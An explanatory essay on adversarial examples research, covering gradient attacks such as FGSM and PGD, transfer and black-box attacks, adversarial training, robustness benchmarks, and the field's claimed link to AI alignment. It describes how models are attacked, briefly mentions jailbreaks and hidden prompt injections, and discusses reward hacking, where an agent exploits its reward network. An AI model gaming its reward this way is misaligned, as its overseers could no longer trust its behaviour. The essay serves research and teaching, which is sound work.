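# Adversarial Examples Research as a Precedent and a Warning for AI Alignment

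## What adversarial examples are and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph that looks ordinary to a person but has slightly changed pixels that cause a neural network to misclassify it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) described such images and coined the name. Research on the subject has since grown to more than 16,000 papers. Some of the researchers who built up the field valued it as a small, workable piece of the larger problem of AI alignment.

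Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not test. Untested situations are the hard part, because a system can pass every test its developers thought of and still fail elsewhere. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) presents adversarial examples as evidence that "even simple algorithms can behave very differently from what their designers intend".

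### The 2013 finding

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each of its classes. Szegedy and colleagues tested what researchers had generally assumed, that a good classifier would give the same answer to two nearly identical images. For a given photograph and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change to the pixels (the perturbation) that would make the network return that label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the chosen label. They then varied the weighting to find roughly the smallest change that still produced that label.

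The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. With AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, they took randomly chosen pictures that the network had classified correctly and altered them so that it labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still received the right label.

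This was odd because the networks generalised well to new photographs, which seemed to show that they had learned something about what the objects look like, and a change nobody can see does not alter the object. The images also transferred, meaning that they fooled networks they were not built against. Szegedy and colleagues had not expected this, because they thought any such weak spots would be accidents of a particular training run. Images they built against a digit network with two layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time in a smaller network trained separately, while stronger random noise caused none. In the other direction the rate was 6.6%. Transfer also occurred between networks that had no training images in common.

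The result drew attention partly because of its timing. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper, recalled in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that machine learning first matched people on several benchmarks in about 2013. Before then, mistakes were normal, so few researchers were interested in another kind. He also credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with concurrent work on gradient-based attacks, published earlier in 2013.

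### How an attack works

Training a network and attacking it use the same calculation. A network has weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label y of an input x. In training, a developer holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." His example is a photograph of a tabby cat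 that a network labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

The attacker needs some limit, since without one they could simply swap the cat for a picture of guacamole. The usual limit gives the following problem, in which δ is the perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The images x + δ that satisfy the limit form the norm ball of radius ε around x. A norm measures the size of a change. Most of this research uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. A common alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that is the field's main benchmark, the usual limit is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

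Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to attack in one step. Close to x, the loss is roughly its present value plus a sum over all the pixels, in which each pixel contributes its change multiplied by its gradient. To make that sum as large as the limit permits, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

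$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α, computed a new gradient at each, and after every step pulled back any pixel that had strayed more than ε from its original value:

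$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here Π pulls the image back into the norm ball. When the procedure starts from a random point inside the ball, it is now called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Kurakin and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50,000 photographs. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but larger values barely lowered it further until they began to destroy the content of the picture. The many-step attack fooled the network more often, with finer changes that left the content intact.

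Both methods assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see the model's internals and so compute its gradients. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Such an attacker can use transfer by training their own model, building adversarial examples against it, and submitting those to the target.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise largely from linear behavior, rather than from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which early guesses had blamed. They illustrated this with a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the one-step attack shifts its output by ε × m × n, because the attack moves every input by ε in the direction that helps the attacker, and the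 effects add up.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose that the average absolute weight is 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The worst-case shift is then

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If each input instead moves by the same amount but up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The remaining shift in the output grows with the square root of the number of inputs (a factor of about 55) rather than with the number itself. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is about 0.017. If the standard logistic function converts the output score to a probability, the model gives the correct class a probability of 71% for a clean image that scores 0.9. Random changes barely affect that probability, while the attack lowers it to 48% and changes the model's answer.

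The example shows how changes too small to notice can have a large combined effect, and why random noise is much less effective than an attack. It also shows why the problem gets worse with more inputs. With ten times as many inputs and the same average weight, the worst-case shift is ten times as large. The example also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Models that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights, so an attack aligned with one model's weights will be roughly aligned with the other's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier the images they had built to fool a deep network. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

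The linear explanation is weaker for deep networks, which are not linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* acknowledged that the explanation did not cover all the mistakes that carry over between models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption directly. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the researchers computed exactly where a network passes from one piece to the next along a line through the input. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict form of the linear explanation. It weakens the idea that many small contributions accumulate less, since a function can bend often and still climb steadily. The arithmetic also does not explain where the weights come from,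 and in particular why ordinary training should produce a model that responds so strongly to patterns people cannot see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) answered in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns are informative. They define a feature as any quantity computable from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label across the dataset, and non-robust if a perturbation within the norm ball can reverse that correlation. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any useful feature, whether or not a person could perceive it. To test this, they took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on it and tested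 it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% when they had chosen the new labels at random, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so that the visible content of the training images was consistently misleading, and the new network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. If so, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same hidden patterns from the data, and a network that ignores those patterns will usually lose some accuracy.

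The harsher version is more convincing, because traces of visible information could have helped the network in the random one. Neither version shows that every adversarial example arises this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Later work has disputed what the hidden patterns are, and the field has several partial explanations but no settled one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns should be called "useful", because a network should be able to learn good general representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January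 2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots peculiar to one trained network.

### Training against attacks

Developers can compute worst-case inputs as easily as attackers can, and training a network on them is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues made this fast enough to be practical by using their one-step attack. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from attacked ones. On MNIST, the network's error rate against one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

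That figure describes resistance to the attack the network had trained on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that at larger values of ε, networks trained on one-step attacks overfitted to them and showed no resistance to PGD. They proposed to begin from a statement of what a robust network should achieve, and wrote it as a problem with two layers:

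$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem described above, finding the worst perturbation of a given image. The outer part is the developer's problem, choosing the weights that minimize the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current network on each image in a training batch, uses the attacked images to update the weights, and repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about problems of this form, justifies the update if the attack finds the maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

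Adversarial training requires a network with far more capacity than ordinary classification does, and small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer to every image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the customary ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under attack at ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% correctly.

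### Robust accuracy

The last of those figures is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each of them within the stated limits. For a classifier f and n test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An image counts only if the classifier is right about it everywhere in the norm ball.

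Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, though they noted that it does not rule out isolated worse points. For many other defences, the true robust accuracy turned out to be far below the reported figure.

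To make results comparable, *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed values of ε and a fixed attack, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the evaluator. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 result it reports at ε = 8/255 is 75.28% robust accuracy, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary classifier. Across the 98 models in that category, average clean accuracy was 12 points below that ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a slightly higher robust accuracy of 76.63%, but this figure is not directly comparable because the network behaves randomly and must be tested with a different version of AutoAttack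 that averages gradients over repeated runs.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best model reached 74%, showed people a sample of the attacked images that had fooled it. They estimated that people would classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Benchmarks that keep the original labels count sensible answers to these images as mistakes, so 100% is the wrong target. Even so, the best models remain about 15 points below people on a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes.

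### Two definitions

The trouble with labels stems from the reason researchers use norm balls. Goodfellow explains in his 2018 lecture that they would like to know how a classifier behaves on any input, but nobody has labelled all possible images. They can assume that a label still holds for images close to the labelled one. The norm ball therefore extends labels to nearby inputs, and ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct answer, whether or not a person could notice the change. Goodfellow describes the exercise as a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clearly defined and hard to win.

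Many researchers nevertheless defined an adversarial example narrowly, as a small perturbation of an input that the model had handled correctly. The 2013 paper used the term this way, and theoretical work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still does. Goodfellow, who coined the term, came to prefer a broad definition that he and his co-authors had set out in the OpenAI post of 2017, which covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. This definition doesn't require an original image or a small change. Mistakes are judged against the correct answer, to which human perception is only the best available approximation. The input also doesn't have to fool the model, since otherwise a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Goodfellow counts his photograph of an apple in a mesh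 bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had looked for a setting that would confuse the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same wording and adds that nothing about the input itself needs to be special as long as an adversary supplied it.

The choice between the two affects what researchers can claim to have studied. A spammer who writes a fresh message to get past a filter has produced an adversarial example in the broad sense, although there is no original message to center a norm ball on. The same goes for a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The robust accuracy reported on leaderboards covers neither case, because it measures resistance to small perturbations of known images. A model could score perfectly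 on it and still fail on the apple in the bag.

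## How one finding became a subject with more than 16,000 papers

### Attacks on spam and malware filters

Spammers were trying to get past machine learning filters about ten years before anyone altered a photograph to fool a deep network. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first research on the problem to 2004. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied filters that score a message by adding up a weight for each word. A spammer can misspell words that count towards spam and add words that usually appear in legitimate mail. If the spammer starts with the words with the largest weights, a few changes can get the message past the filter, and people can still read it.

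Before 2010, researchers had already tried training spam filters with more even weights so that spammers would have to change more words. This helps only against an attacker who can change only a few inputs. An image attacker changes every pixel, so the effect of the attack depends on the average weight, and spreading the weights evenly need not lower it.

Marco Barreno and colleagues took a more general view in 2006, separating attacks on the training data, now called poisoning, from attacks on a finished model, now called evasion. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks. NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, held a workshop on machine learning and computer security in 2007.

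Work from 2013 anticipated much of the later research. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried the most aggressive evasion they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got past a nonlinear version of the detector, and they guessed that its nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and colleagues thought that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. They followed the gradient of the classifier's output, as later attacks on images do, and evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. They also altered handwritten digits from MNIST, and found that attacks developed on a substitute model often worked on the real target. Šrndić and Laskov then used the new attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

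So security researchers already knew about gradient attacks, attacks that transfer between models, and a defence that had looked strong because the attack on it was weak. The deep learning literature developed largely separately from this work. Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject while trying to see what networks had learned, and had expected their perturbations to visibly change the object or its background. According to Biggio and Roli, later deep learning papers rediscovered projected gradient descent and the use of substitute models to attack defences that hide their gradients.

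Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history, but another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), also finds that the newer papers often overlook the older ones. The separation was not complete, since Carlini (2018) put the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues among the preliminary papers on his reading list for newcomers.

The limit on the attacker did change between the two literatures. In the older work, a spammer might rewrite every character of an email. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool a network because they were studying how sensitive networks are, and many later researchers kept that aim when they wrote about security. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception, since a real attacker would use all the freedom available to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

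### Counting the papers

Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the previous two years on arXiv, where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. By November 2019 Carlini was pointing readers to a list of more than 1,000 papers. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the Waseda University research group that has continued it. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, bringing the total to 16,503.

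The two parts of that total come from different methods. Carlini called his list unfiltered, in contrast to the short one he recommended to newcomers, so it included papers regardless of quality. Waseda University continues the list automatically with arXiv papers from 15 September 2025 onwards. It trained a classifier on the wording of the papers in Carlini's list and keeps new papers that score at least 40%. Given one paper from Carlini's list and one from outside it, the classifier scores the listed paper higher 99.8% of the time.

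It therefore matches his choices well up to 2025, but some irrelevant papers still pass the cut-off. One entry for August 2026, with a score of 73%, is about using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an ordinary attack on web databases. Many others concern poisoning or jailbreaks. So the sum is a fair estimate of the size of the broad literature, but it is too high as a count of papers on small perturbations. It is also hard to tell whether growth has sped up. Carlini's list grew by an average of at most about 180 papers a month after late 2019 and the continuation by about 240, but the change of method could account for some of the difference.

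Carlini also made a separate count, with a result in the same range. To collect defences for the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with 612,495 arXiv papers. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose or study defences. They kept the second filter loose to avoid missing any.

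Some of the growth came from the growth of deep learning as a whole. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts the rise in deep learning papers on arXiv at almost sixfold in five years, so the subject would have gained many papers just by keeping pace. In its early years it grew faster than deep learning did. The counts by Biggio and Roli and by Carlini imply roughly five times as many papers in 2018 and 2019 as in the two years before, if both counts include the same kinds of papers.

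### Why the subject spread

Most of the evidence on why the subject grew so large is what participants said at the time and the order of events. It supports some explanations better than others.

Two groups published gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013, but only one of them set off a boom. *Learning Securely*, an early article on the subject in Communications of the ACM, credits the 2013 paper that Goodfellow co-wrote with Szegedy with having "launched the modern wave". The article opens its discussion with a picture of a school bus that a vision system took for an ostrich. Anyone can see that mistake, whereas a malicious PDF that gets past a detector looks ordinary. Biggio and Roli, whose own 2013 paper drew less notice, also link the "enormous interest" to surprise that the changes were almost invisible. But Szegedy and colleagues had attacked the kind of network that the whole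 field of machine learning was then adopting, and that choice of target may explain as much as the pictures do.

The experiments also needed little computing power. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which every entry had to process 100 images within 500 seconds. The one-step attack that the organisers supplied as a baseline took 17 seconds. The rules of a follow-up contest, reported in *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper about one of the entries, specified a machine with 24 GB of memory and an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics card, which a university laboratory could afford. Adversarial training needs far more computation, so the low requirements applied mainly to attacks and to defences that add something to an existing network. It is a reasonable conjecture that these requirements drew people in, since a student could start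 with a network that someone else had trained.

Researchers also had a number to improve, robust accuracy, which let an author say in one line that a new defence beat the last one. A standard benchmark came later. Nicolas Papernot, who worked on both attacks and defences, told Communications of the ACM that the field had not yet established one. The organisers of the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) wanted to "facilitate measurable progress", and RobustBench opened its leaderboard in 2020, when Carlini's list had already passed 1,000 papers. A shared leaderboard therefore cannot explain the early growth, but competition over robust accuracy might. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini urged researchers to measure progress by how much they learned rather than how much robustness they gained, which suggests that many were measuring it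 by robustness.

#### Attacks and defences

When researchers propose a defence, others try to break it, and a successful attack prompts further defences. Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one assigns to each class. They reported that an attacker needed eight times as much distortion against it. Within a year Carlini and David Wagner had defeated it with a new attack, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. The exchange produced at least two papers and left the problem open. In his 2019 talk, Carlini reviewed defences from six conferences between 2016 and 2018, marked all or some of those from each as broken, and asked whether the field was in a "constant cat-and-mouse game".

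Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. The two counts rose together until about 2015, and attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since. Zhang argues that attack papers are easier to publish because an attack has to succeed only once, on one model and under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attacker and still leave the model accurate.

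We would expect near-equal numbers if each kind of paper prompts the other, but the numbers do not prove that this happens. Zhang's reviews also cover subjects such as privacy and federated learning, and three of the reviews focus on defences, which raises the defence count. Carlini and colleagues found possible defences in only about one in six of the papers they selected. Individual cases such as distillation are better evidence, because we can see which paper responded to which.

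#### Free software

Free code libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox spared researchers from writing the standard attacks themselves. In the Foolbox example on *Awesome Adversarial Machine Learning*, a page that compares such tools, a user needs only a few lines of code to wrap a trained network, choose the fast gradient sign method and supply a list of values for ε. The library returns the altered images and a record of which ones fooled the network. These tools clearly made papers quicker to produce, though we can only guess how many more papers they led to.

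The US government later paid for tools of this kind. DARPA (2021), the Defense Department's research agency, announced the release of Armory, a platform for running the same attacks on different defences, and improvements to the existing Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library. The release also included photographs for testing physical attacks on object detectors and a set of deliberately breakable defences from Google for people to practise attacking. The literature was already large by then, so these tools can at most have added to its growth.

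#### The 2017 competition

Google Brain, then a research group at Google, organised a competition for NIPS 2017 and said its aim was to accelerate research on adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues gave AI safety as one reason for the work, but they argued for a contest because researchers who propose a defence cannot easily tell whether it works or just hasn't been tested against the right attack. Independent teams that want to win will test it better than the researchers themselves.

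Teams submitted programs between July and October 2017. Each attack altered 5,000 images that the organisers had kept secret, with ε between 4/255 and 16/255, and every defence then classified every altered image. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence, and a defence scored a point for each correct label. The organisers scaled all scores to between 0 and 1. The final round included 107 defences, 91 attacks designed to produce any wrong label, and 65 designed to produce a particular one.

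The contest is a documented cause of at least some papers. A team led from Tsinghua University won all three tracks and wrote separate papers on its defence and its attack. The defence was a network that removes perturbations from an image before classification. The attack carried over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which kept it from fitting too closely to one network and so helped it transfer to others. More contests followed in 2018.

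Its scoring rewarded average accuracy over worst-case accuracy, which affected what the entrants learned. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average, because most of the attacks did little damage to it, but only 11.8% against the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, came 24th.

#### Road signs, the press and government money

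In the summer of 2017, Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues posted a paper on stop signs that they had altered with stickers or a printed pattern resembling wear. A neural network read them as 45 mph speed limit signs. On 4 August, Autoblog (2017) reported that researchers had "figured out how to hack self-driving cars". Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* said they had hacked into an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and tested it. Even the respected security blog Schneier on Security, in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), wrote of causing a car to misread the sign.

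Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) pointed out that the researchers had trained their own classifier on a library of sign images and had not tested any commercial system. The experiment did not involve a car, and whether anyone would attack one this way is a separate dispute.

The story reached the people who award grants. When DARPA launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it used the stop sign as its example. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (DARPA, 2019) says that alterations to a sign tricked machine learning "used by a self-driving car", which repeats the error in the press reports. This shows that officials found the example useful for explaining why they were spending the money, but it does not show that press coverage led them to spend it. The coverage probably also drew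 researchers into the subject, though that is conjecture.

GARD ran for 48 months in three phases. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called its part a "multimillion-dollar" effort. In the funding call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA asked for theory, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests, and excluded work aimed solely at particular attacks. It also barred the teams from inventing attacks. They were to defend against attacks already in the literature and any published during the programme, so GARD depended on other researchers for new attacks.

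Like the software, this money came too late to have started the boom. The call already referred to "a rapidly proliferating field" with dozens of attacks and defences. GARD may have supported part of the growth since 2019, the period in which most of the 16,000 papers appeared.

### Where the papers go now

AI venues published 629 of the 1,162 papers in Zhang's sample, and security venues published 279. The security venues published about two attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each published slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Computer vision conferences published far more attack papers than defence papers, with a ratio of 4.6 to 1 at CVPR, the best known of them. These figures are a poor guide to the last few years, because new papers take time to appear in reviews.

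The Waseda University list is a better guide to recent subjects. It has 226 papers for August 2026, and many continue older lines of research on malware detectors, satellite images, face recognition, and clothing that hides its wearer from a camera. Several describe attacks on models that control robots. Judging by their titles, about a third of the August papers with scores of 56% or more concern language models, with topics such as jailbreaks and instructions that an attacker hides in a document for a model to read. The share is about one in eight among papers that score at least 90%, and nearly half among those that score between 56% and 69%. The classifier learned from Carlini's list and evidently scores this work as less typical of the subject. The cut-off probably excludes some of it, so the true share may be higher.

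## The case that adversarial examples brought machine learning researchers to safety

In February 2017, OpenAI published a post by Goodfellow, Papernot and four colleagues that asked machine learning researchers to work on adversarial examples for the sake of AI safety. The post called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term and that was hard enough to need a serious effort. People usually thought of AI safety as the problem of controlling agents much more intelligent than humans, which nobody could experiment on, but adversarial examples were a way for anyone to make an ordinary image classifier misbehave. The post ended by inviting readers to join the research or to join OpenAI.

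One defence of later work on adversarial examples is that it interested people in safety who would otherwise have ignored it. John Maxwell doubts that studying adversarial examples is a good use of time, but he thought they had been great for getting machine learning researchers to pay attention to alignment. His opinion carries some weight because he had no reason to flatter the work, but it is only an impression. The defence succeeds only if adversarial examples are a good argument for taking safety seriously and that argument changed researchers' minds.

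### A failure that no one can deny

In 2016 most public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines, and some critics found it too speculative to be useful. Because of adversarial examples, sceptics could no longer object, for one kind of failure, that no existing system behaved in the way people feared. Someone who looks at an adversarial image can see that the model has misclassified it, without first accepting a forecast about future AI or a theory of human values.

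The failure also occurs in ordinary models, including every network that Szegedy and colleagues studied. OpenAI pointed to the same weakness in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers had attacked video game agents trained with three widely used algorithms. Imperceptible changes to the screen made one agent move its paddle down in Pong when it should have moved up, and made it harder for another to spot enemies in Seaquest. Safety researchers worried mainly about agents, and these attacks caused wrong actions rather than just wrong labels.

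Researchers could also measure the failure and see whether a new training method reduced it. Few other safety problems allowed this at the time.

The most important step in the argument concerns what ordinary tests can establish. Suppose a classifier labels all 10,000 images in a test set correctly. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate on images drawn in the same way is below about 3 in 10,000. This is good evidence about the average case, but it tells us almost nothing about the worst one. At the usual limit of ε = 8/255, an attacker can set each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image to as many as 17 different levels. The norm ball around one image therefore contains up to

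$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

images. If only one in 10<sup>100</sup> of them fooled the classifier, nobody would ever find one by sampling at random, but there would still be about 10<sup>3680</sup> of them. An attacker who follows the gradient might reach one in a few steps. So a model can do extremely well on average and still have an enormous number of failures within easy reach of anyone who looks for them.

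Stanislav Fort, who works on defences for image classifiers, argues that alignment poses the same difficulty as computer vision. People can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down how they do it, so developers train a network on labelled examples. The network ends up agreeing with people on almost all images, but a deliberate search still finds some on which they disagree completely. Fort thinks people cannot specify their values either, and that developers convey them to AI systems by similarly crude means. He expects these systems to also disagree with people in hidden cases, which a fixed set of test questions would miss. He wants researchers to solve vision first because it is a narrower task with good benchmarks, and he believes they will have to solve it on the way to alignment.

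The pessimistic half of Fort's argument is the stronger one. If a training method leaves catastrophic disagreements in a task as simple as sorting small pictures into ten classes, we should not assume that a similar method will convey human values without such disagreements. The hopeful half depends on the further assumption that a solution in vision would carry over to human values.

The existence of such inputs also doesn't show that a system is unsafe, since an input that nobody ever presents to a model does no harm. The argument therefore depends on an attacker or some other process that seeks out the bad inputs. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave alignment researchers a reason to study attacks even if they only worry about accidents. He argued that if someone tries to make a model deceive its user and fails, the model will not deceive the user by chance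 either. That is a good reason to want models that withstand attack, but a model that an attacker can fool may still never fail by accident.

### Robustness in two safety agendas

An answer to that gap had already appeared in 2016, in the paper whose title OpenAI's phrase recalls. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to replace talk of extreme scenarios with problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They listed five, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

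- avoiding harmful side effects, such as knocking over a vase to clean faster;
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend;
- overseeing a system when thorough checks are too expensive to make often;
- letting a system explore without doing serious damage, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
- coping with situations unlike those in training, such as a factory floor.

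Adversarial examples are not on the list. The last problem is the closest to them, but it concerns a change of circumstances and does not involve an attacker. Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples under reward hacking instead. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. To prevent this, developers might reward something more abstract, such as whether the office is actually clean, and train a neural network to judge it. The robot would then look for whatever that network scored most highly. If the network made the kind of mistakes that image classifiers make, the robot could end up exploiting them as an attacker would, even though nobody intended an attack.

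This connection between adversarial examples and alignment is real but limited, and it does not depend on spammers or hackers. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy, but called adversarial examples "just one manifestation of reward hacking" and warned that resistance to them would solve only part of the problem. An agent can also hack its reward by closing its eyes, for example, which does not require fooling a neural network. The paper listed security, meaning what a malicious person can do to a machine learning system, among related subjects such as privacy and fairness.

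*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) ranked robustness much higher than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had five years earlier. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2021 paper divides safety into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "external safety", which means using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks. It defines alignment as building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, and robustness as building models that withstand rare events and attackers, which have their own section.

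The reasons given for that section had also changed. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about intruders and malware that evade detectors, and people who distort an image to get it past a copyright filter. These are all security problems, and they don't include the robot that fools its own reward network. The paper did connect attacks with accidents in another way, suggesting that a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do might also handle rare events better. It advised against concentrating on small perturbations and asked for work on changes that people can see and on attacks the defender has not met before.

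Policy researchers also classified adversarial examples as a safety problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduced its readers to adversarial examples together with an "AI safety approach" for preventing the failures they cause.

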